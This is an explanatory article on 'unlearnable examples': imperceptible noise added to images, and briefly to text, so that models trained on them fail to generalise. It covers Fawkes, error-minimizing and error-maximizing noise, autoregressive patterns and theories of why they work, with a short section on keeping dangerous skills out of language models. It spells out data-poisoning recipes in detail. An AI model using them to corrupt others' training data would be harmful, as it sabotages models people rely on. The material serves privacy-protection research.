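# What research on unlearnable examples implies for keeping dangerous capabilities out of language models

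## What are unlearnable examples, and what were they built to protect?

An unlearnable example is a piece of training data altered so that people can use it as before, but a machine-learning model trained on it performs badly on ordinary data. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *Unlearnable Examples*. They wanted people to be able to post pictures of themselves online without giving face-recognition companies free training material. The first unlearnable examples were photographs, and other researchers have since extended the idea to text, audio and three-dimensional scans.

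Research on unlearnable examples involves two parties. The protector alters data to stop others from learning from it, and the trainer trains a model on the altered data and wants the model to learn. Many papers call them the defender and the attacker, although the "attacker" may only be training a model on pictures from the web.

### How a model learns from data

The models discussed here are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of values, called parameters, that training adjusts. In the training cycle that Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes, the network makes a prediction for each example in a batch, and the system compares each prediction with the correct answer, called the label. The difference is the loss for that example.

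The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The training algorithm nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch, usually passing through the whole dataset many times. An example whose loss is already close to zero produces almost no gradient, so it barely changes the model. Huang and colleagues' method exploits this by adding tiny changes, called error-minimizing noise, that push the loss on each protected image towards zero.

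The trainer wants a model that generalises, meaning one that performs well on new data from the same source as the training data. Low training loss is only a means to that end. A model that had memorised every training picture would have no training loss but might still fail on a new picture. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) distinguishes the goal of the optimisation algorithm, which is to reduce error on the training set, from the larger goal of reducing error on new data. Researchers can't compute the error on new data exactly, because it is an average over every possible input from the source. They instead keep some labelled data out of training and use the loss on this test set as an estimate, as *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) explains.

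Researchers judge unlearnable examples mainly by clean test accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test examples that a model gets right. Lower accuracy means better protection. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, random guessing is right about 10% of the time. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a common network reached about 95% accuracy after ordinary training and less than 20% after training on altered images.

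### Scraped faces and the first cloaks

By early 2020, worry about scraped photographs had focused on Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches to police forces. *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators, describes how the product works. An automated crawler collects images of faces from public web pages, including Facebook, YouTube and Instagram, along with each page's title and link. A neural network turns each face into a vector of 512 numbers. When a client uploads a photograph, the system computes its vector, looks for similar vectors in the database and returns the matching pictures with links to their source pages. The database then held more than three billion images. Fortune (2020) named the US Department of Justice, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, Walmart and the NBA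 among the company's clients.

Clearview did not ask the people in the pictures for consent, arguing that it didn't need to because the images were publicly available. The Canadian regulators disagreed, because people had posted the pictures for different purposes and had no reason to expect Clearview to use them this way. Clearview rejected the findings, though it had already left the Canadian market. It also told the regulators that its crawler did not collect images behind privacy settings, but that doesn't help people who want a public profile picture.

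Legal remedies have been slow. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a fine the UK's Information Commissioner issued in 2022 was still before the Court of Appeal in October 2026. The two sides were disputing whether UK privacy law applies to a foreign company working for foreign police. Meanwhile, Clearview's collection has grown to more than 70 billion images, according to *Clearview AI*, a trade-press profile by Biometric Update.

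Within weeks of the first news reports, *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) proposed a tool that people could run on their own photographs before posting them. It relies on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, carefully chosen changes that cause a model to misclassify them while a person sees nothing odd. Fawkes adds such a change, called a "cloak", to each picture. If a company scrapes the cloaked pictures and trains a model on them, the model learns to associate the person with features that their real face lacks, so it fails to match them to an ordinary photograph, such as one from a street camera. Because the user cannot know which model the company will train, Fawkes computes the cloak against available face-recognition models, in the hope that the effect will carry over to others.

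Shan and colleagues reported protection rates above 95% for Fawkes, which had been downloaded 500,000 times by April 2021, according to *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). In *LowKey*, which presents a rival tool, Cherepanova and colleagues (2021) objected that the tests against commercial services used a gallery of only 50 images, that the supposedly invisible changes were often visible, and that Fawkes assumes face-recognition companies train their models on each individual's pictures. The last objection seems the most damaging. Clearview's system, as the Canadian regulators describe it, needs a network that turns faces in general into useful vectors, not one that learns each person as a separate category, and Clearview can train that network on other people's photographs. A company can defeat both Fawkes and LowKey by waiting for better face-recognition technology,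 a result that a later revision of *Ulixes* (2020) summarises.

### The protector's position

Huang and colleagues had the same aim as Fawkes, but whereas Fawkes steers the model towards a wrong identity, an unlearnable example is meant to give the model nothing useful to learn, whatever the picture shows. They proposed it as a general way to protect data, with faces as one application.

Huang and colleagues assume that the protector has fairly little power. The protector can change any of their own data, but only once, before it goes online, so later improvements in the method can't help pictures already posted. The protector can't interfere with training, so the trainer chooses the model, settings and preprocessing. The protector also can't see the rest of the training set, which may contain millions of pictures from strangers. Finally, people must not notice the change. In Huang and colleagues'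 example, a selfie must still look good enough to serve as a profile picture.

The protector adds noise *δ* to each image *x*, producing *x′* = *x* + *δ*, and leaves its label unchanged. The condition ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* keeps the noise small. In most of the experiments *ε* is 8/255, so no colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 8. Earlier work on adversarial examples treats changes of that size as imperceptible. The protector succeeds if a model trained on the altered images does poorly on clean test images, ideally no better than random guessing.

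The main experiments alter the entire training set, which a protector who owns only part of it could not do. A case study on face recognition comes closer to a real user's situation. Huang and colleagues added noise only to the pictures of 50 of the 10,575 people in a dataset. They computed the noise using a separate, small collection of celebrity faces, since an ordinary user would have no access to the company's data. The trained model then recognised clean photographs of the 50 protected people only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for the rest.

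That result protects the 50 people against a model that learns each person as a category. The same study also tested verification, where a system compares the features it extracts from two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. The model still performed well on the protected people, although somewhat worse than on the others. Training on thousands of unprotected people had taught it how faces differ, and it could apply this to faces whose own training pictures had contributed little. Huang and colleagues note that about a quarter of the dataset's identities would have been enough to train a high-quality feature extractor. Verification fell to roughly chance only when they altered every picture in the dataset. They conclude that stopping a model from learning to extract features is "much more challenging" than stopping it from learning a category. Clearview also works by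 comparing vectors, so the original privacy complaint resembles this harder problem.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, add intellectual property to the original motive of privacy. A hospital or financial firm, for example, might want its valuable dataset to be worthless to a competitor who steals it. They also make the much more ambitious suggestion that the technique could keep malicious parties from using public data to train models for harmful purposes. Even for protecting privacy and intellectual property, the evidence comes mostly from the laboratory. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, surveyed unlearnable examples and four other families of image protection, including Fawkes-style filters. They found that researchers had tested most of the protections against opponents who adapt little or not at all, and that there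 was little evidence from outside controlled benchmarks.

### Similar names, different techniques

Several other techniques sound similar to unlearnable examples or use similar mathematics. Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular data from a model that has already trained on it. Watermarking leaves data as learnable as before but embeds a hidden signal that lets the owner show later where a copy came from or how the data was used. A backdoor attack plants a trigger in the training data, and the resulting model behaves normally until the trigger appears in an input. A test-time adversarial example fools a trained model on a single input without changing what the model learned.

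Some of these can be combined. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds a watermark to unlearnable images, because an owner whose dataset leaks may need to prove ownership as well as disrupt training. The most similar technique is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data to damage a model. When poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, Li and colleagues find little difference between it and unlearnable examples except the intention.

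The word "unlearnable" also has a different meaning in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems repeatedly and is rewarded for correct answers. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) found mathematics problems on which small language models hardly improved, even though they sometimes answered correctly. Depending on the model, between 17% and 30% of the initially hard problems were of this kind. Chen and colleagues trace the difficulty to how the models represent the problems internally. Unlike examples made unlearnable to protect data, these problems had not been altered to prevent learning.

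### From photographs to dangerous skills

Capability acquisition means that a model gains, through training, the knowledge or skill to do something it could not do before. This is usually the purpose of training, but language models can also learn skills that society would rather they lacked, such as helping a user make a biological weapon. A protector in this setting would be guarding the public against what a model can do, rather than guarding a photograph, as Huang and colleagues' protector did.

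Unlearnable examples are designed to stop a trainer from benefiting from data, so they might also keep a language model from learning a dangerous skill. Language models, like face-recognition systems, learn from material that other people put online, and *TextCloak* (2026) has already applied unlearnable examples to text for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) large language models in instruction following and reasoning. The analogy still needs testing, because the owner of a photograph succeeds if a model gains nothing from that photograph, whereas keeping a skill out of a model requires closing every route to it. In the face study, other people's clean pictures provided such a route.

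## How does error-minimizing noise stop a model from learning?

An image classifier gives each category a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct category. The derivative of this loss with respect to the correct category's logit is *p* − 1, so the learning signal at that logit has size 1 − *p*. Error-minimizing noise is meant to make this signal small.

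Suppose a half-trained model assigns a probability *p* of 0.5 to the label "bird" for a photograph of a bird. The loss is 0.693 and the signal at the "bird" logit is 0.5. If a small change to the pixels cuts the loss to 0.01, *p* rises to about 0.99 and the signal falls to about 0.01, a fiftyfold drop. The signals at the other logits add up to the same amount, so they shrink too. Backpropagation passes these signals back through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter, so the photograph now has roughly a fiftieth of its former influence on those adjustments.

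The arithmetic applies to the model the protector used to compute the noise. A trainer starts with a new network, which gives each of ten categories a probability of about 10% whatever the noise. Its loss on a protected picture is about 2.3 and the signal is 0.9, so at first the picture affects training strongly. The protection works only if new networks learn the noise quickly, so that the loss falls sharply before they have learned much about birds.

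### The min-min objective

Ideally, the protector would choose the noise that makes the trainer's finished model perform as badly as possible on clean data. This is a two-level problem because the finished model depends on the noise. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* that solving it directly is intractable for neural networks, since a single improvement to the noise would require backpropagating through an entire training run.

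Huang and colleagues solve an easier problem instead:

min over *θ* of 𝔼 [ min over *δ* of *L*( *f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y* ) ], subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here *x* is a training image, *y* its label, *δ* its noise and *ε* the limit on that noise (8/255 for CIFAR-10). The surrogate *f*, with parameters *θ*, is a network that the protector trains to stand in for the trainer's unknown model. *L* is the cross-entropy loss, and 𝔼 is the average over the training set.

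The inner minimisation finds, for each image, the noise that lowers the surrogate's loss the most. The outer minimisation finds the parameters that lower the same loss on the noisy images. Replacing the inner "min" with "max" would give the formula for adversarial training, in which a model is trained on inputs perturbed to raise its loss.

This objective doesn't include clean test accuracy. Huang and colleagues expect that a model which reaches low training loss with the help of the noise will do badly without it, but only experiments can show whether this is true.

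### How the algorithm runs

Since both minimisations lower the same loss, the order of work matters. If the protector fully trained the surrogate first, it would already classify the clean images well, and the noise could hardly lower the loss further. Huang and colleagues therefore let the surrogate learn only a little at a time:

1. Starting from random parameters, train the surrogate for *M* steps on images carrying the current noise. Each step uses one batch of images, and *M* is 10 for CIFAR-10.
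2. Freeze the surrogate and improve the noise across the whole training set.
3. Count how many noisy training images the surrogate misclassifies. Stop if the share is below a set threshold, and otherwise go back to the first step.

The second step uses projected gradient descent, which repeats the update

*x′* ← Π( *x′* − *α* · sign(∇*L*) )

where *x′* is the noisy image. The gradient ∇*L* is now taken with respect to the pixels and not the parameters. It gives the direction in which each colour value should move to change the loss. Taking only the sign means that every value moves by the same amount *α*, up or down. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has strayed more than *ε* from the original. The minus sign makes the loss fall. With a plus sign, this would be the standard way of making an adversarial example.

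Huang and colleagues set *α* to *ε*/10, or 0.8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For noise fitted to individual images, they take 20 steps in each round. The noise added to a colour value can therefore change by up to 16 units per round, enough to cross the whole permitted range from −8 to +8.

The protector can fit the noise in two ways. Sample-wise noise gives each image its own pattern, and Huang and colleagues' published code stores 50,000 patterns for CIFAR-10. Class-wise noise gives all images in a category the same pattern, so CIFAR-10 needs ten. Fitting class-wise noise takes one gradient step per image in each round and stops once the surrogate's error falls below 10%, while fitting sample-wise noise continues until the error falls below 1%.

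Class-wise noise is convenient because the protector can add an existing pattern to a new picture without computing anything, but it is easier to remove. A trainer can recover the pattern by averaging the images in a category, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, note that one leaked original could expose the pattern for all the images that share it.

### What the noise did to trained models

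In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues used ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, as the surrogate to compute noise for every CIFAR-10 training image. Another ResNet-18, trained from scratch on the noisy images, reached 19.93% accuracy with sample-wise noise and 16.42% with class-wise noise, down from about 95% without the noise.

A protector can't choose the trainer's network, so Huang and colleagues also trained three other networks on data with the same sample-wise noise. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 reached close to 20% accuracy, and VGG-11, an older and simpler design, reached about 29%. All of these are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. In later tests of error-minimizing noise, a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them to one another, reached 41%.

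The larger photographs in ImageNet, a big labelled collection, needed a larger change, so Huang and colleagues raised the limit to 16/255 for the 100 categories they used. ResNet-18 then reached about 12% accuracy with sample-wise noise and less than 3% with class-wise noise, compared with 1% for guessing.

They also tried protecting a single category by adding noise only to the "bird" pictures in CIFAR-10. The trained model failed to recognise clean birds but classified the other nine categories as well as before. Yu and colleagues later measured this effect with error-minimizing noise. When one randomly chosen category carried the noise, accuracy was 2.4% on that category and 94.6% on the rest. When five categories carried it, accuracy was 3.1% on those and 93.8% on the others. This selectivity is attractive for keeping out dangerous capabilities, because damage to one thing a model learns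 need not spread to everything else.

The face-recognition study was another selective test, and accuracy on the protected people fell to 16%. Huang and colleagues computed the error-minimizing noise on a combined set of pictures of the 50 people they wanted to protect and 100 celebrities.

Computing the noise is slow. Yu and colleagues, using one graphics processor, needed about an hour for CIFAR-10 and almost eight hours for the ImageNet subset. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to keep data out of models, describes some later methods that change parts of the recipe. Sparsity-Aware Local Masking alters only some of the pixels, Perturbation-Induced Linearization saves time by using a linear classifier as the surrogate, and Unlearnable Clusters works without labels.

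### The noises that failed

Huang and colleagues compared their noise with two alternatives of the same size, one of which was random noise. When every image gets its own random pattern, the pattern has no connection with the label, so a network can't lower its loss by learning the pattern and has to learn from the image itself. When Fowl and colleagues repeated this test, ResNet-18 still reached 90.5% accuracy.

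The other was error-maximizing noise, which is used in adversarial examples. It should backfire, by Huang and colleagues' reasoning. If the noise lowers the model's confidence in "bird" from 50% to 5%, the learning signal rises from 0.5 to 0.95, so the picture has more influence than before. In their sample-wise experiments, models trained on such images still generalised.

Class-wise random noise came closer to working. Every picture of a bird carries the same random pattern, so the pattern predicts the label perfectly, and a model trained to the end scores near chance on clean pictures. But the network takes a while to learn the pattern, and until then it learns from the pictures themselves. A trainer who regularly tests the model on some clean images can keep the version that scores best on them, a routine practice called early stopping.

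Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, measured how much this helps. They trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded its peak and final accuracy on clean test data. With class-wise random noise, accuracy peaked at 66.6% and fell to 11.6%. With class-wise error-minimizing noise, it peaked at only 33.2% and finished at 19.2%. With sample-wise error-minimizing noise, it peaked at 33.8% and finished at 32.8%, noticeably weaker protection than Huang and colleagues had reported. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argue that protection should be judged by peak accuracy, which seems right, because a trainer has no reason to keep the final model if an earlier one was better.

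### Error-maximizing noise, done properly

Within months, Fowl and colleagues got error-maximizing noise to work, and it outperformed Huang and colleagues' method. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images and froze it. They then used projected gradient descent to raise this model's loss on each training image, keeping the original labels and the limit of 8/255. A new ResNet-18 trained on the altered images classified only 6.25% of clean test images correctly, worse than guessing.

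The main difference seems to be the number of gradient steps used to make the noise. Huang and colleagues used 20 per image, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out, and Fowl and colleagues used 250. In Fowl and colleagues' tests, ResNet-18's accuracy was 76% with a one-step attack, 17% with 50 steps and 10% with 100. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a final accuracy of 62% for noise made in 10 steps and 8% for noise made in 250, although they used different networks to make the two sets of noise.

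Effort can't be the whole explanation, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tried an attack that combines recolouring, slight warping and added noise. It fooled ordinary trained networks 91% of the time on average, about as often as the 250-step noise, yet a model trained on its images still reached 80% accuracy. Results also depend partly on chance. Fowl and colleagues report that the basic version of their method is sensitive to its random starting point, and that their published figures come from one of their better sets of noise.

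The content of the noise appears to matter more than how much it raises the loss. Fowl and colleagues' second version shows this more clearly because it steers each category towards a particular wrong one. On CIFAR-10, every bird picture gets noise that makes the frozen model classify it as a dog, but keeps the label "bird". A new model trained on these pictures learns to associate dog features with the label "bird", so at test time it classifies clean pictures of dogs as birds. Fowl and colleagues found that the trained models' mistakes followed this pattern.

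The researchers tested this explanation by changing the labels. They gave each noisy image from the first version the label that the frozen model assigned to it, then trained a new ResNet-18 on the same pixels. It reached about 76% accuracy on clean images, compared with 6% under the original labels. So the noise did carry useful information, but the original labels had paired it with the wrong categories. A trainer can't easily relabel the images this way, because doing so requires a model like the protector's, trained on clean data.

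On CIFAR-10, untargeted noise works about as well as targeted noise, so targeting a wrong class does not explain why Fowl and colleagues succeeded where Huang and colleagues had failed. Targeting makes a much bigger difference on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Models trained on images with untargeted noise reached 36.6% accuracy there, compared with 1.45% for targeted noise. Fowl and colleagues suspect that untargeted noise pushes most pictures towards the same few wrong categories, so it carries little information about the label and the network does not learn to use it.

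Noise that raises the loss can also protect images, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that protection depends on leaving the model nothing to learn. A new model trains on the noisy images without difficulty and classifies 99.99% of them correctly, but it gets only about 6% of the clean originals right.

TensorClog, an older method that tries to shrink the gradients directly, protects data less well than error-minimizing noise. Models trained on images protected with TensorClog reached 84% accuracy in Fowl and colleagues' comparison and 48% in Yu and colleagues'.

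Error-maximizing noise is vulnerable to early stopping. In a test by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, a model trained on the 250-step noise reached 57.3% accuracy at the eighth epoch before its accuracy collapsed. Error-minimizing noise still protects better when the two are compared by peak accuracy.

### Replacing the surrogate with a formula

Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, returned to the protector's original two-level problem. They avoided simulating a training run by using a theoretical result about extremely wide neural networks. As the layers of a network become infinitely wide, training it becomes equivalent to a calculation with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called the neural tangent kernel:

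*K*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) = 𝔼 [ ∇*f*(*xᵢ*) · ∇*f*(*xⱼ*) ]

Each ∇*f* describes how the network's output for one input would change if its parameters moved, and the average is over random starting parameters. If the product is large, a training step on one picture will also change the network's output on the other.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, explain how the attack uses this. The protector computes the similarities among the noisy training pictures, and between those pictures and a set of clean ones. From these similarities, the labels and a training time *t*, the protector can calculate the wide network's average predictions on the clean pictures without training it. The protector can then adjust the noise by gradient steps to make those predictions worse.

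The setting *t* determines when in training the noise takes effect. A small *t* makes the noise more likely to take effect before a trainer stops early.

The noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 92% to 33%. This is a weaker effect than that of error-minimizing noise, even though the method targets the protector's goal more directly, perhaps because real networks are far from infinitely wide. On a two-category version of ImageNet, accuracy stayed above 70%, where guessing would give 50%. The method also takes a lot of computing resources because it compares pictures in pairs. Yuan and Wu process the data in blocks to save memory, but smaller blocks weaken the attack.

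### Patterns made without a model

Yu and colleagues did not use a surrogate model. They had noticed that a simple linear classifier could sort the noise from several earlier methods by category, and they wondered whether any noise with that property would stop a model from learning.

Yu and colleagues assigned each category its own corner of a high-dimensional cube and scattered random points around it, one for each image. They turned each point into a grid of flat coloured patches, each eight pixels wide, then made the grid faint enough to be hard to see and added it to the image. The patches were essential, because when the researchers assigned the random values to single pixels instead, ordinary cropping and flipping during training undid the protection.

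ResNet-18 reached 13.5% on clean test images after training on these pictures. The patterns took less than three seconds to make for the whole of CIFAR-10, and the procedure never looks at the images, only at their labels. In the face-recognition test it brought the protected people down to 13.6%, slightly better than error-minimizing noise had managed, without needing any celebrity photographs. (Fowl and colleagues got 8%, but with a face-recognition model that had already been trained on the dataset in question.)

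Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, also generate patterns from a rule, but theirs look like complicated texture. Each category has a rule for every colour channel, made up of eight random coefficients. To make a pattern, the protector fills the first two rows and columns with random numbers. A three-by-three-pixel window then slides across the image, and at each position the rule computes the ninth value as a sum of the other eight, weighted by the coefficients. The protector discards the random border and scales the remaining values down to the permitted size.

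Because the starting numbers differ, no two bird images carry the same pattern. But all the patterns follow the same rule, which a convolutional network can detect with a single small filter. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues showed this by setting the parameters of a three-layer network by hand so that it classifies the patterns perfectly. The same ten sets of rules worked on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, they reduced ResNet-18's test accuracy to 11.75%. They reduced a vision transformer's to 19.7%, compared with about 41% for both error-minimizing and error-maximizing noise.

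Sandoval-Segura and colleagues limit the total size of the change rather than the change to each value. Their limit of 1 is stricter in one respect, because noise that moved every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 would have a total size of about 1.7 on their measure.

The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for each construction. The ResNet-18 figures come from Yu and colleagues' comparison, except those for the autoregressive patterns, which are Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' own results. For the last column, Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained a larger network, ResNet-50, that had already been trained on other images.

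| Construction | What the protector needs | ResNet-18, from scratch | ResNet-50, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise | A surrogate trained alongside the noise | 19.9% | 30.8% |
| Error-maximizing noise | A model trained on clean data | 6.3% | 76.6% |
| Neural tangent attack | Kernel calculations over the dataset | 33.3% | 55.3% |
| Linearly separable patches | Labels only | 13.5% | 47.3% |
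| Autoregressive patterns | Labels only | 11.8% | 58.0% |

Error-maximizing noise goes from the best protection on the smaller network to the worst on the larger one. Three rivals beat error-minimizing noise on the smaller network, but it gave the strongest protection of the eight methods Hapuarachchi and Xiong tested on the larger one. The two columns also differ in pretraining and research group, so we can't tell which difference changed the rankings. Hapuarachchi and Xiong warn that such rankings depend heavily on the dataset and the model.

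## Why does it work, and does the model really learn nothing?

Error-minimizing noise lowers the loss on each picture, error-maximizing noise raises it, and Yu and colleagues' coloured patches don't depend on the picture. All three stop a network from generalising, so a low loss before training can't explain them all. Researchers have proposed several other explanations, but none covers every case.

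It is also unclear whether a network that fails the test has learned nothing. This matters for keeping a skill out of a model, because a skill that is present but unused may be easy to bring out later.

### Noise as a shortcut

The leading explanation is that the noise acts as a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer only in the training data. A network can reach a low loss by sorting the training pictures by their noise, so it learns little about wings or beaks. The shortcut doesn't help with clean test pictures, which have no noise.

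Yu and colleagues made this idea precise by observing that a linear classifier can sort the noise by category almost perfectly, a property called linear separability. Such a classifier scores each category by a weighted sum of the colour values, so it can pick up only very simple patterns. Yu and colleagues suggested that unlearnable examples need linear separability.

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, found a counterexample. They took eleven kinds of unlearnable CIFAR-10 data, subtracted the clean image from each protected one, and trained a linear classifier on the remaining noise. It fitted ten kinds almost perfectly, but only 39.58% of the autoregressive patterns. The same kind of classifier fitted 53.88% of the clean images, so the autoregressive patterns are harder for a linear model to fit than the images themselves, yet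 they still stop a ResNet-18 from generalising.

Linear separability is therefore not necessary, but the evidence still fits the broader idea that the noise acts as a shortcut. A small convolutional network can classify the autoregressive patterns, so they are simple for the kind of network they target. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested directly whether networks rely on the noise. They took noise from randomly chosen protected pictures, added it to clean test pictures, and checked whether the trained network gave the category the noise came from. With autoregressive patterns it did so 99.5% of the time, whatever the test picture showed.

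Robust error-minimizing noise, a variant designed to withstand adversarial training, was an exception in the same test. It determined the answer only 18% of the time, although it held ordinary test accuracy to about 23%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report that this noise is linearly separable, meaning that a linear model can classify the noise alone. But the deep network doesn't seem to use it as a pattern that carries over from one picture to another. Separability therefore shows that a shortcut is available, but doesn't establish that the network takes it.

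In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report that linear classifiers trained on unlearnable CIFAR-10 data still got more than 30% of clean test pictures right, while some deep networks fell to about 10%. This is another objection to the idea that the noise is only a linear shortcut, because such a shortcut should fool a linear classifier at least as badly as a deep network.

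Part of the reason may be that noise is harder to find on top of a picture than alone. A linear classifier fits error-maximizing noise perfectly, but one that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained on the protected pictures fitted only 62% of them. This can't be the whole reason, because a linear classifier fitted all the pictures with sample-wise error-minimizing noise.

Whether a pattern works as a shortcut also depends on the network. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, autoregressive patterns cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 94% to 17%. A two-layer network without convolutional filters reached 56.8% when trained on the same protected data and 56.2% when trained on clean data.

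### Lost information

Zhu and colleagues' own explanation concerns a network's features, the numbers it computes from a picture just before its final layer. They propose that effective noise reduces the mutual information between the features of a clean picture and those of its protected copy:

*I*(*Z*; *Z′*) = *H*(*Z′*) − *H*(*Z′* | *Z*)

Here *Z* is the clean features and *Z′* is the protected ones. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the second term is the uncertainty about *Z′* that remains once *Z* is known. If the mutual information is zero, the features of a clean bird picture give no information about the features of its protected copy.

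Mutual information is hard to estimate when there are hundreds of features, so Zhu and colleagues projected the features onto 2,000 random directions and averaged the estimates. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.712 with clean data, 0.640 with error-minimizing noise, 0.587 with error-maximizing noise and 0.562 with autoregressive patterns. Across ten kinds of noise, larger reductions in mutual information tended to go with larger losses of accuracy (rank correlation 0.78). This account has the advantage of covering the autoregressive patterns. It also fits the finding that shallow networks are less affected, since they have fewer layers in which a small change to the pixels can grow.

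But the size of the reduction is a poor predictor of the damage. Random noise lowered the estimate from 0.712 to 0.675 and reduced accuracy by a third of a percentage point. Error-minimizing noise lowered the estimate by about the same amount again, to 0.640, but reduced accuracy by another 70 points. The correlation may also be weak evidence about the cause. If a network responds to the noise and ignores the picture, its features for the clean and protected copies will have little in common, whatever made it respond that way.

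Zhu and colleagues got better evidence by deliberately changing the mutual information. Adding a penalty on mutual information to the procedure for making error-minimizing noise lowered test accuracy from 24.2% to 15.6%. They also designed a new kind of noise based on the same idea, which lowered accuracy to 9.95%. However, the new noise works by making the features of protected pictures more alike within a category and less alike between categories. That is also a good way to make a strong shortcut, so its success supports both explanations.

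They offer a theorem as well. Under several assumptions about how the features are distributed, it gives

clean error ≤ protected error − 4*I*(*Z*; *Z′*) + 4*H*(*Y*) + *D*/2

where *H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the labels and *D* measures how far apart the two sets of features are. Lower mutual information raises the right-hand side, which is a ceiling on the clean error. A higher ceiling allows the network to fail but doesn't make it fail. The ceiling is also very high to begin with. An error rate can't exceed 1, while 4*H*(*Y*) is already about 9.2 for ten equally common categories, so the inequality rules nothing out unless the mutual information is large.

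### Gradients that stop agreeing

Liu and colleagues made effective noise with only a linear classifier. They trained the classifier on clean pictures, then chose noise that it could easily sort by category and that hid each picture's own category from it. This took about 40 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with 27 minutes for error-minimizing noise in their tests. After training on the altered pictures, ResNet-18 had 12.8% accuracy on clean test pictures, and four other deep networks had between 14% and 20%.

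They suggest that unlearnable examples in general make deep networks behave more like linear ones, which limits what the networks can represent. Their evidence is indirect. They measured linearity by vulnerability to a one-step adversarial attack, which works well on functions that are nearly linear around an input. At the smallest attack size, the attack lowered the accuracy of a network trained with noise on half its pictures by 10 to 25 points more than that of a network trained on the clean half alone, for all eight kinds of noise they tested. But a network can be vulnerable for other reasons, and one that relies on faint patterns in the pixels would presumably be vulnerable even if it weren't especially linear.

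Their account of gradients is more informative. Suppose a share *α* of the training data is protected, and let *g*ᵤ and *g*꜀ be the average gradients from the protected and clean pictures. After a small training step of size *s*, the loss on the clean pictures changes by about

−*s* [ *α* *g*꜀ · *g*ᵤ + (1 − *α*) ‖*g*꜀‖² ]

The first term is the contribution of the protected pictures. If the two gradients are orthogonal (at right angles), this term is zero, so the protected pictures neither help the network with clean pictures nor interfere with what it learns from them.

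Liu and colleagues checked this by measuring the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. By the tenth epoch it was close to zero for every kind of noise. But their theorem assumes it is zero throughout training, and early on it often wasn't. For error-maximizing noise and autoregressive patterns, the cosine stayed above 0.9 for the first three epochs, so a small step that lowered the loss on protected pictures would also have lowered it on the clean originals. For error-minimizing noise, the cosine was already slightly negative after one epoch and never rose above 0.24 after that.

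This describes when protected pictures stop being useful but doesn't explain why. It does suggest that networks learn something from some kinds of protected data before they start relying on the shortcut.

### Features behind a failing score

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used deep feature reweighting to look for this hidden learning. An image classifier has a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features (512 for ResNet-18), and a final layer, which turns those features into a score for each category. A network can fail because its features are useless or because its final layer relies on the wrong ones.

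To tell these apart, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on protected pictures and saved a copy after every epoch. They froze each copy's feature extractor and trained a new final layer on 5,000 clean pictures, a tenth of the original training set. Then they measured each copy's accuracy on clean test pictures and reported the highest. For comparison, they did the same with an untrained ResNet-18 with random parameters. Its accuracy was 35.97%, so only a higher score suggests that training on the protected pictures produced useful features.

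| Training data | Accuracy after ordinary training | Best accuracy with a new final layer |
|---|---|---|
| None (random features) | – | 35.97% |
| Error-maximizing noise | 7.96% | 69.99% |
| Class-wise random noise | 10.03% | 66.79% |
| Autoregressive patterns | 13.77% | 58.73% |
| Neural tangent attack | 40.78% | 57.12% |
| Linearly separable patches | 25.75% | 43.31% |
| Error-minimizing noise, sample-wise | 24.56% | 39.56% |
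| Error-minimizing noise, class-wise | 14.49% | 34.09% |

Error-maximizing noise, which had the lowest score in the middle column, left the network with the best features. This makes sense because the network learns real features under the wrong labels, and a new final layer can correct the labels. These features improved as training went on. With autoregressive patterns and random noise, useful features appeared in the first few epochs and then deteriorated. For the autoregressive patterns, this is consistent with the gradients Liu and colleagues reported.

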